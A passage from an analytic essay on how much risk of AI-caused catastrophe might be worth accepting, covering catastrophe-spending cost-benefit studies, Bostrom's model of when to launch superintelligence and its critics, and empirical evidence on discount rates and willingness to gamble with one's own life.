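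Jones's calculations assume that people value avoiding everyone's death as much as avoiding the same number of separate deaths. Chevalier tests this assumption against US spending to avoid a different global catastrophe, a large asteroid hitting the Earth. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of the larger objects that pass near the Earth, but at first gave it little money to do so. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the course of a harmless asteroid.

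She estimates that, without this work, the yearly probability of an asteroid strike fatal to the United States or a substantial part of it would be 2.4 in a million. She guesses that the work has halved that probability. Over ten years, this prevents about 4,100 expected deaths in a population of 340 million. The work cost about $3 billion, on a generous estimate, or roughly $0.75 million for each death prevented. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now, and less than a tenth of the official values of around $10 million or more.

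The estimate is rough. About 40% of the risk comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, and the calculation assumes that a hit from any of them would kill everyone in the country. Counting only the asteroids that could end civilisation raises the implied value of a life to about $1.2 million. Including benefits beyond the first ten years would lower it.

A bigger problem is that people can pay little for something they value highly. A family that buys a $20 smoke detector would probably have paid much more. To infer what a life is worth to society, we need to know what the next billion dollars would have achieved and why Congress didn't spend it. Chevalier assumes that further spending would work as well as the first $3 billion did. If it would have worked much less well, the United States may just have paid much less than the protection was worth. She accepts that adjusting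 for this would raise the implied value, but thinks spending would probably still be low by official standards.

Polling doesn't support low public concern as an explanation, though it's possible that people think extinction is less bad than the same number of individual deaths. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults gave asteroid defence the highest priority for NASA, and only 9% said the agency shouldn't do it. Answering cost respondents nothing, so the survey doesn't show that they would pay $10 million per life saved, but the results hardly suggest indifference.

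The more plausible explanation is poor policy. Chevalier suggests that people find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and so don't press politicians to spend more. This problem could be worse for AI, where even experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe. Countries can also leave the work to others. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on asteroid defence, and other countries spend almost nothing. With AI, a country that wants the economic benefits might take more risks while others pay for safety.

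Governments do spend large sums on some global dangers. Lashkari puts current US spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, which is hundreds of times NASA's budget for asteroids. Climate change has more predictable effects, and people have campaigned about it for decades. So the $0.75 million is better evidence of what governments will do about an unfamiliar danger than of how much their citizens value their own lives. Using it as the value of a life would undo much of Jones's case, because spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade would then have to lower the risk by 1.2 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is impossible if the risk is only 1%.

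### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend more to prevent catastrophes, even by the standards it already applies to road safety and pollution. They consider the combined risk from AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

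They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. If the risk is the same every decade, the chance of a global catastrophe in the next ten years is 1.85%. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within a decade, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a road accident.

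Shulman and Thornley then propose measures including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 of a percentage point. This would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valuing each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, and discounting by 7% a year for a decade gives a benefit of $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive today, which exceeds the cost of the measures even if nobody else is counted.

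Those assumptions are deliberately cautious. The two philosophers think a reduction of half a percentage point is more realistic. With that reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are about 20 times the costs. They would slightly exceed the costs even at Chevalier's $0.75 million per life.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on how much the measures reduce the risk, and there is little evidence about that. To defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This claim is a judgement, though not an extravagant one. Even the cautious version assumes that a dollar reduces the risk about twelve times as much as it does at the start of Jones's baseline, which is why their measures pass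 a test that his baseline fails.

The evidence is better for pandemics than for AI. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 of a percentage point would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures cost less than that and can be justified without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. They account for most of the $400 billion. AI research and governance would cost at most $10 billion. On the more favourable assumptions about discounting and the value of a statistical life, that spending would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 160,000.

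Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but don't want governments to set budgets by it. Longtermists often argue that it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, which would justify almost any sacrifice today for a tiny fall in the risk of extinction. A government that followed this argument might cut pensions and medical care, pay scientists not to work on slightly risky technologies, and build underground colonies whose inhabitants could never leave. Most voters don't care nearly enough about the existence of future people to accept such policies, so no democratic government could keep them up. Shulman and Thornley also think it would be wrong to impose them against citizens' wishes.

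Longtermists could answer that their view need not be so demanding. Someone can believe that future people matter as much as present ones and still think there are limits to what a government may take from its citizens. But a government would still need to know how much safety a billion dollars must buy to be worth spending. In cost-benefit analysis, the answer depends largely on what citizens themselves would pay.

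According to Shulman and Thornley, longtermists would lose little by accepting government policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The best ways to prevent extinction are mostly good ways to save lives now, so the government would pay for them anyway. Each further measure then has less risk left to remove. In their example, safer laboratories and disease monitoring would each halve a 1% risk. The first one adopted cuts the risk by half a percentage point, and the second cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

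The main exception is spending that does little for people alive now, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would let citizens decide how much to spend on it. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough to build extensive ones.

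## Nick Bostrom's model of longer life against extinction risk

In Jones's calculations, a lower death rate justifies much more risk than great wealth does. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also considers the benefit of a lower death rate. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) if all that matters is how long and how well they live. The paper takes a person-affecting view, so it leaves out future generations, although Bostrom is well known for arguing that they matter enormously.

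Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as some critics do. Without an operation, a patient with advanced coronary disease might live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill them at once or give them many more years in better health. People today are in a similar position, since about 170,000 die every day and nearly everyone alive now will die within a century unless medicine changes radically. But a failed operation, unlike human extinction, leaves the patient's children alive, and many objections to the paper start from that difference.

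### The break-even risk

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. By the formula for p*, launching superintelligence now instead of never raises life expectancy if the probability x that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

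The general rule also allows for changes in the quality of life. Someone who faces the same chance m of dying every year can expect to live 1/m more years, and if each year has quality q, those years are worth q/m. Let m₀ and q₀ describe life before the launch, and m₁ and q₁ life after a successful one. In the same formula, V₀ is now q₀/m₀ and V₁ is q₁/m₁, so launching is better if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

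If AI added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. It would be 67% if all 60 years were also twice as good as life today, and 93% if they were ten times as good.

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. He later said that he picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, but a smaller one would have made little difference, since even 400 years would give a limit of 90%.

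Readers focused on the 97% figure in the forum debate about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and Bostrom replied that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. He meant only that launching superintelligence raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%, in a model that ignores how the benefits are shared and whether extra years lose value. A 97% risk would be acceptable only to someone who values every extra year equally, however distant, and cares about nothing else.

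A footnote in Bostrom's paper allows the probability of catastrophe to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader objected that, read this way, the same arithmetic would justify killing almost 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that many people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had an equal chance. Both are reasons not to decide by average life expectancy alone.

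An average also doesn't show who benefits. Another reader asked what would happen if only billionaires got the treatments. If 1% of people lived for 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, average life expectancy would be about 54 years. The rule would then permit a 25% risk of killing everyone, even though 99% of people would gain nothing.

The rule gives death a value of zero and includes no worse outcomes. Some readers thought that a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, a possibility that would lower the limit. But Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate a higher chance of losing control of it than of extinction.

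### How long to wait

Most of the paper is about when to launch superintelligence, because waiting gives researchers time to make it safer. Suppose their work cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. If the risk starts at p₀, then after t years it is p₀e^(−rt), where r is the rate of safety progress. Meanwhile people keep dying of other causes at a rate m₀, which is 2.5% a year if they have 40 years left on average. A person's expected remaining years are then

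(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the years they can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years.

When the risk is p, waiting one more year lowers it by about r × p. The price is m₀ × (1 − p), the chance that the person dies during that year when a launch would have saved them. The year itself is also worth living, which is worth a tiny amount, m₁, on this scale. The gain and the cost are equal when

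p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, people should wait until it falls to 19% and then launch. At a risk of 50%, waiting a year removes about five percentage points of risk and loses about 1.3 points to ordinary deaths, so waiting is better. At a risk of 5%, waiting a year removes half a point and loses 2.4 points, so people should launch at once.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 5% | at 20% | at 50% | at 80% |
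|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting buys so little safety that people should usually go ahead while they are still alive to benefit. If it falls by 90% a year, two years of work removes nearly all of it. The longest waits come between these extremes, and only when the initial risk is high. (The published table has at least one mistake. For an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year it gives 14.3 years, but a forum reader who rebuilt the model found that the right answer is 31.4.)

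Binder's earlier paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), weighs the danger of launching AGI against other threats to humanity, such as bioweapons, that superintelligence might remove. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and concluded that selfish people should accept more risk. Bostrom's thresholds are much higher, mainly because he counts every ordinary death as a harm of waiting.

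However, Bostrom's model counts too many deaths. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The model's rate of 2.5% is three times as high because it gives everyone the same chance of dying at every age, while real deaths are concentrated in old age. This barely affects the choice between launching now and never launching, but it makes short waits look much more harmful than they are. With a death rate of 0.8% and safety progress of 10% a year, people should launch once the risk falls to about 6%, instead of 19%. Starting from a risk of 20%, they should wait about a decade instead of eight months.

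### Impatience, better lives and the value of extra years

Bostrom next adds a pure time preference (ρ) of 3% a year, a conventional rate rather than a measured one. The 40 years people have left then count as 18, and the 1,400 years count as 33. This lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 44%. It would be 61% at his lower rate of 1.5% and 32% at his higher rate of 5%.

He then assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and adds risk aversion (γ) over discounted, quality-adjusted years of life. Bostrom uses a γ of 0.26, from health economics studies that mostly imply values between 0.15 and 0.35. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would also refuse that bet, but would accept it if winning made their remaining life just over two and a half times as long.

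The table adds these assumptions one at a time. The acceptable risks follow from Bostrom's formulas, and the waits are his results for a risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Acceptable risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | at 50% | at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
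| Life also twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| γ of 0.26 over years as well | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting affects the acceptable risk most. A γ of 0.26 alone would lower it only from 97% to 93%. Someone with both that γ and the 3% discount rate who expected life to be no better than it is now would accept a 35% risk. If AI added only 20 years to life, with no improvement in quality, a 3% discount rate would lower the acceptable risk to 15%.

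When life after the launch is no better than life before it, impatience always favours waiting, because it reduces the value of extra centuries far in the future. Impatience can favour launching sooner if life afterwards is much better, because people want the improvement soon. But no improvement is large enough to justify launching immediately at every level of risk. At a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress a year, even an infinitely good life would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above 34%, because waiting would raise people's chances of getting that life by enough to outweigh the delay.

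Some of the longer waits in the paper effectively mean "never", because nobody alive today would live to benefit. For example, with a 3% discount rate, an 80% risk and safety progress of 0.1% a year, the best wait is 612 years.

### A short pause before deployment

Bostrom replaces the simplifying assumption of steady safety progress with a more detailed forecast. He thinks researchers will make only moderate progress until AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he does not sharply distinguish from superintelligence) exists, because until then they can study only weaker systems. He expects a burst of progress once it exists, because researchers can then test the real system in confinement and get its help with their research. In his scenarios, the risk first falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for another year, which together cut it nearly in half.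 After that, progress slows to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and then to 2% a year.

This makes a short pause between building AGI and deploying it worth more than the same delay at other times. Suppose AGI is five years away, launching it today would carry a 20% risk, and this risk falls by 5% a year until then. The risk is about 15% when AGI is ready, and the best pause is a little over nine months, which reduces it to about 9%. In all six scenarios where AGI is at least five years away, the best pause is no longer than 16 months if the initial risk is 50% or less.

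Bostrom also considers what people should do if they could make AGI arrive sooner, and sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI would otherwise take 20 years and the initial risk is 50%, the best course is to build it immediately, pause for 16 months and launch at a risk of about 26%. Letting AGI arrive on schedule and then pausing would lower the risk to about 10%, but the launch would come two decades later.

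The advice depends on the burst of progress, and nobody has measured whether it would happen or how large it would be. If a month of research with the finished system achieved no more than a month without it, waiting before AGI arrived would be no different from waiting afterward. The scenarios also assume that the burst would be just as large if AGI were rushed.

Changes in the ordinary death rate would also alter the best pause. If AGI were available now at a 20% risk, and the death rate then doubled because the world became more dangerous, the best pause would shrink from 16 months to less than seven. If medicine instead stopped ageing before the launch, people would lose less by waiting. At an initial risk of 50%, the best pause would lengthen from 16 months to about six years, or to 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. One forum critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely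 such medicine is without superintelligence, even though it would change his conclusions considerably. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as another reason to pause late.

In the final version of the model, people do not know how dangerous the system is. The risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The probability that the system fails a test equals its actual risk, so a system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten. People can use the tests to identify a very dangerous system, but not to reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

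Testing replaces a fixed launch date with a rule to launch early after good results and late after bad ones. If AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15% to 17%, because people no longer delay systems that look safe. The gain is small, at most 3.6% of expected value, which Bostrom says is partly because he assumed weak and infrequent tests. Tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

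### Who gains from haste

Old and sick people have the most to lose from waiting. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a person with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and a person with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, the acceptable risk would be almost the same for both, at 99% and 96% respectively, so they disagree mainly about timing.

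Poor people should also want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain, much as Jones found for consumption. People in poor countries are younger on average, but their lives are shorter, and Bostrom finds that on average they have slightly fewer years left to lose than people in rich countries. On a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, society should therefore launch earlier than a simple average of everyone's interests would suggest.

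Bostrom argues that the young don't deserve priority just because they have had less life. He asks us to imagine a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose. He thinks the 20-year-old's claim to it is at least as strong as the 10-year-old's.

What he calls the "full cup" view is a more serious challenge. On this view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. Superintelligence would therefore offer less, and young people would have the most to lose from a failed launch. A 30-year-old who was certain to reach 70 and placed no value on later years would accept no risk for a longer life, but would accept a risk of up to 50% if the launch doubled the quality of the years before 70. If the full cup view is right, society should wait much longer than Bostrom's main results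 suggest.

He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now often come with it. People restored to youthful health, with their friends still alive, would have as much reason to go on living at 90 as at 30. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left even when they are ill. But the calculations without discounting assume that people would value life in their 800s as much as life in their 80s, and the study provides little evidence about that.

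### Children, the future and consent

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected in the forum debate that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. In Kulveit's view, the patient in the surgery comparison has no say, and a social planner chooses when to operate. He also expected people to repeat the comparison but forget the assumptions behind it. The economics blog Marginal Revolution introduced the paper in a 2026 post, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, by quoting its abstract, which opens with the surgery comparison but mentions the person-affecting view in the next sentence.

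Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethical view, and wanted to work out what that part implies. He also argues that concern for younger relatives and concern for older ones roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want to hurry to save their parents. That holds only if people care equally in both directions. If parents would sacrifice more for their children than their children would for them, the balance shifts towards waiting.

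He accepted that people don't want the world to end, but said this belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he had put off and might never write. Leaving out this preference makes a large difference if people discount the future. With a 3% discount rate and no improvement in the quality of life, the acceptable risk is 44% if people place no value on humanity's survival (a continuation value, F, of 0), 28% if they value it as much as the rest of their own lives (F = 1), and 7% if they value it ten times as much (F = 10). Without discounting, raising F from 0 to 10 lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to 76%.

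A reader tested the timing model in a similar way, by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the initial risk is 20% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years to launch instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to about 1,000, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

Oliver Habryka, another participant, thought the person-affecting view too unappealing to be worth exploring at such length. He argued that it implies earlier generations should have risked humanity's survival for any faint chance of immortality. He added that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if all living people stayed happy. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future, so the person-affecting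 view describes their behaviour better than longtermism does. Both can be right, since people may care far less about future generations than longtermists do and still care enough to reject a 44% risk.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper reckless, though he says Bostrom has influenced his thinking about AI more than almost anyone. He describes the passage setting aside future generations as a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusions while other people act on them. Bostrom writes that his analysis implies no particular policy, but he ends the paper with practical advice to move quickly towards AGI. Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for choosing which half of a problem to publish first, especially if the other half may come too late.

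Häggström also points out that the paper sometimes recommends an immediate launch at a 95% risk. It does so only in the simplest timing model, and only when waiting brings no safety progress. With any of the discount rates Bostrom tries, and life no better than today, the recommendation in that case changes to never launching. Häggström's broader objection doesn't depend on the exact figure. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and wouldn't name even 1%. He considers it paternalism to overrule them on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests, and he refuses to accept that when everyone might die as a result.

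Häggström most wishes the paper had discussed consent. He grants that asking every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In his reply to Kulveit, Bostrom had said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, and that working out the trade-offs can help whoever has to choose. He added that the processes that decide the outcome for AI will probably be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. Häggström worries about this, and especially fears that the chief executive of Anthropic will read the paper as a reason to speed up.

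## Measured impatience and willingness to gamble with one's own life

Much of Bostrom's result depends on how impatient he assumes people are. A pure time preference (ρ) of 3% a year cuts the risk worth accepting for 1,400 years of life from 97% to 44%, and he took the 3% from convention. Economists have tried to measure how impatient people are, and health researchers have asked how large a risk of death people would take for a longer or healthier life. None of these studies concerned AI, but their results can replace some of the assumed numbers.

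### The threshold for an impatient person

Someone who faces the same chance m of dying every year has a probability e^(−mt) of being alive in t years. If they also discount at a rate ρ, a year at that distance counts for e^(−(ρ+m)t) of a year now. Adding up all the future years, each of quality q, makes their life worth q/(ρ + m). Putting this into the formula for p*, with q₀ and m₀ for life as it is and q₁ and m₁ for life after a successful launch, gives

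acceptable risk = 1 − q₀(ρ + m₁)/(q₁(ρ + m₀)).

The table applies this to people who have 40 years left to live and would get 1,400 if the launch succeeds. Bostrom's own tables stop at a discount rate of 5%, but some studies suggest much higher rates. In the last column, a failed launch still kills everyone at once, but the benefits of a successful one take ten years to arrive.

| Discount rate | Longer life, same quality | Longer life, twice as good | Twice as good, after ten years |
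|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| 10% | 19% | 60% | 30% |
| 20% | 11% | 55% | 12% |

At a discount rate of 20%, the 1,400 years count as five and the 40 years count as about four and a half, so a longer life is hardly worth any risk. A better life can still be worth a large risk if the improvement starts at once. If life became twice as good on the day of the launch, even an infinitely impatient person would accept a 50% risk. If the improvement took ten years to arrive, impatience would matter again. Some delay seems likely, since new treatments usually need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

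### Lump sums and pensions

The best-known measurement of impatience comes from the end of the Cold War, when the United States cut its active-duty forces from about 1.9 million to 1.5 million. The government encouraged mid-career personnel to leave by offering a choice between a lump sum and yearly payments for twice as long as they had served. Pleeter and Warner (2001), in *The Personal Discount Rate*, studied the choices of more than 65,000 people who left. These people were choosing between large sums of real money, unlike the volunteers in most experiments.

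According to *Discount Rate Analysis for Blended Retirement System Lump Sum Payments* (Horowitz, Tate and Warner, 2017), a typical enlisted member with nine years' service could take about $22,300 at once or $3,700 a year for 18 years, nearly $67,000 in total. The two offers are worth the same at a discount rate of 19%, so anyone with a lower rate should have taken the yearly payments. About 95% of people in this position took the lump sum, as did over 90% of enlisted personnel and about half of officers across the whole programme.

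These choices imply an average discount rate of 35% for enlisted personnel and 10% for officers. With a different assumption about how impatience varies between people, the averages are 54% and 19%. Inflation accounts for about three percentage points of each figure, because the yearly payments didn't rise with prices.

Ten years later, members of the same forces looked far more patient. Between 2001 and 2007, people reaching their fifteenth year of service could take $30,000 in exchange for a smaller pension. In a survey of those who had faced the choice, 49% of enlisted personnel and 13% of officers had taken the cash. *Discounting, Cognition, and Financial Awareness* (Simon, Warner and Pleeter, 2015) estimated discount rates of about 7% for enlisted personnel and 2% to 4.3% for officers. Looking back, about 60% of those who took the cash thought they had chosen correctly, compared with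 over 90% of those who kept the full pension.

Horowitz and colleagues think circumstances explain much of the difference. The earlier offer came suddenly, in a recession, to people who were about to lose their salaries and may have needed the cash to live on. The later choice involved no change of job. A third of the enlisted personnel in the later study were also saving in a plan that earned 3% to 5% a year after inflation, which makes no sense for anyone with a discount rate of 35%.

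Discount rates vary widely around the average. In a 2004 survey, enlisted personnel imagined retiring on $19,200 a year and chose the smallest lump sum they would accept in place of the payments up to age 62. About 35% refused even $300,000, which implies a discount rate below 3.5%. Another 11% would have accepted $75,000, which implies a rate above 34%. If they discount years of life as they discount money, the most patient 35% would accept at least a 40% risk of death for 1,400 years of life no better than today's, while the least patient 11% would accept no more than 7%.

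### Discounting years of life

Wages for dangerous jobs offer a more direct measure of impatience. A 25-year-old who dies in an accident loses many more years than a 55-year-old, but most of the extra years lie decades ahead. If workers discount the future heavily, those years hardly matter to them, and young and old should want similar extra pay for the same danger. The extra pay patient workers want should depend much more on how many years they stand to lose.

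*The Quantity-Adjusted Value of Life* (Moore and Viscusi, 1988) used this idea to estimate that workers discount future years of life at 10% to 12%. *Models for Estimating Discount Rates for Long-term Health Risks Using Labor Market Data* (Moore and Viscusi, 1990) compared five models and found rates from 1% to 14%, with margins of error that usually included market interest rates. For a longer life of the same quality, a rate of 1% would justify a 69% risk, and a rate of 14% would justify a 15% risk. The choice of statistical model therefore affects the acceptable risk as much as almost anything in Bostrom's calculation.

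These estimates also relied on crude data. Aldy and Viscusi (2003), in *Age Variations in Workers' Value of Statistical Life*, point out that earlier studies gave every worker in an industry the same risk of death, whatever their age. In manufacturing, workers aged 55 to 64 die on the job at a rate of 4.6 per 100,000 a year, compared with 2.7 for workers in their early twenties. Using age-specific risks, they found that a 60-year-old's value of a statistical life (VSL) was less than half that of workers in their thirties.

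That drop fits patient workers better than impatient ones. A 35-year-old has about 45 years left and a 60-year-old about 22. The older worker's remaining life would be worth about half as much if every year counted equally, but only a tenth less at a discount rate of 10%. Earnings and spending also change with age, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it gives a reason to doubt the higher estimates of the discount rate.

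### What pushes the estimates up

Experiments usually yield higher discount rates than studies of wages or pensions. In *Individual Discount Rates*, Matousek, Havranek and Irsova combined many experiments and found an average of 33% a year after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of studies with odd-looking results to go unpublished. In an earlier version, they found that this bias had doubled the average reported rate. They also found that people are less patient about health than about money.

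| Evidence | Yearly discount rate | Acceptable risk for 1,400 years of the same quality |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments (Matousek and colleagues) | 33% | 7% |
| Leaving the forces, enlisted (Pleeter and Warner) | 32% after inflation | 7% |
| Leaving the forces, officers (Pleeter and Warner) | 7% after inflation | 25% |
| Dangerous jobs (Moore and Viscusi, 1988) | 10% to 12% | 17% to 19% |
| Dangerous jobs (Moore and Viscusi, 1990) | 1% to 14% | 15% to 69% |
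| Pension choice, enlisted (Simon and colleagues) | 7% | 25% |
| Pension choice, officers (Simon and colleagues) | 2% to 4.3% | 36% to 54% |

Most of these figures overstate pure time preference, the only kind of impatience that belongs in the formula. People may prefer $100 today because they are short of cash, expect prices to rise, or doubt that the later payment will come. The psychologists Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma demonstrated the effect of doubt in 1995. When they offered people 100 Dutch florins now or 110 in a month, 82% chose the 100. When each amount had only a 50% chance of being paid, 39% chose the 100. People seem to have disliked waiting largely because it made a sure payment uncertain.

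People may also discount future money because they expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less to them. Suppose someone discounts money at 7% a year, expects their consumption to grow by 2% a year, and has a risk aversion (γ) over consumption of 2. Expected growth accounts for 2 × 2%, or four percentage points, of the 7%. The remaining 3% is their pure time preference, which matches Bostrom's figure.

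People also often demand a much higher return for waiting a few weeks than for waiting many years, and a choice about living for centuries depends mostly on the rate for long delays. When the economists Johannesson and Johansson asked in 1997 about the value of extra years of life between six and 57 years away, the answers implied rates of between zero and 3%. The questions were hypothetical, but the delays were closer to those that matter here. A rate of 20% or 30% is hard to believe for a choice about living for centuries. At rates between zero and 7%, the acceptable risk for 1,400 years of ordinary life is between 25% and 97%.

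Strong short-term impatience could still affect when society launches superintelligence. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but keeps waiting another minute. If the people in charge of a launch were similarly reluctant to face immediate danger, they could postpone it each time the planned date arrived, even though they had thought the date was right until then. He expects competition to prevent this unless a single company or international body controls the decision.

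### Gambling with health

VSL is estimated from risks of around one in 10,000, so it can't directly measure how people would respond to a risk of 10% or 40%. Health researchers ask about larger risks using the standard gamble. A person imagines a treatment that will either restore them to full health or kill them immediately, and the interviewer varies the chance of death until the person finds the treatment and their present condition equally attractive. That chance of death is an acceptable risk in the sense used for AI. If successful treatment wouldn't change how long they live, it equals 1 − q₀/q₁, so a person who would accept a risk of up to 20% values a year in their present condition at 80% of a year in full health.

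The standard gamble offers nothing better than full health, so it is of limited use for studying AI. If life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, a healthy person should accept a 50% chance of immediate death to get it, even if that life were no longer. The higher figures in the table of acceptable risks rely on the same doubling, so anyone who finds that gamble absurd should doubt them too.

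Even people in poor health may be reluctant to give up much life for better health. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. If these patients treated the risk of death as they treated the loss of time, most would accept no more than about an 8% chance of death for excellent health. The people who would make decisions on their behalf systematically underestimated how reluctant they were to trade time for health, and patients still alive a year later had become even less willing to do so. People who expect the old and sick to welcome a gamble on AI could be making the same mistake.

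Other surveys ask people with Crohn's disease, a painful inflammation of the bowel, or multiple sclerosis to choose between hypothetical medicines that differ in effectiveness and in the risk of deadly side effects. If a patient accepted a 0.5% yearly risk of a fatal side effect for a substantial improvement, the risk would add up to about 5% over a decade, far below most of the figures for AI. But such medicines offer relief from symptoms rather than centuries of extra life.

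Researchers have also used hypothetical choices about length of life to measure γ over years. According to Bostrom, the value of living t more years typically rises in proportion to t raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. Subtracting the power from 1 gives γ, for which his main figure is 0.26. With a discount rate of 3% and no improvement in the quality of life, a γ of 0.26 lowers the acceptable risk from 44% to 35%, and the full range of γ gives 32% to 39%. At a discount rate of 10%, the same γ lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to 15%.

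Adjusting for both risk aversion and impatience may count the same preference twice. A person with a γ of 0.26 values 40 years of life 1.67 times as much as 20 years, and so does a person with no risk aversion who discounts future years at 2%. Since the studies measure how people value whole lengths of life, some of what looks like risk aversion could be impatience. In that case 35% is too low for someone who discounts at 3%, and 44% is closer.

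### A risk that no money would buy

The decision analyst Ronald Howard, who coined "micromort" for a one-in-a-million chance of death, posed a question that tests γ over consumption. If someone offered you money to swallow a pill that might kill you, you would want more money as the chance of death rose. Is there a chance so high that no sum would be enough?

The answer depends on whether well-being from money has a ceiling. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, then for any γ above 1 the highest risk that money can buy is

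1/(1 + 6 × (γ − 1)).

This gives the one-in-seven limit that Jones found for a γ of 2. A person who would not take a 50% risk for any sum has a γ of at least 1.17. A limit of 10% implies a γ of 2.5, and a limit of 1% implies 17.5. If γ is 1 or less, there is no limit.

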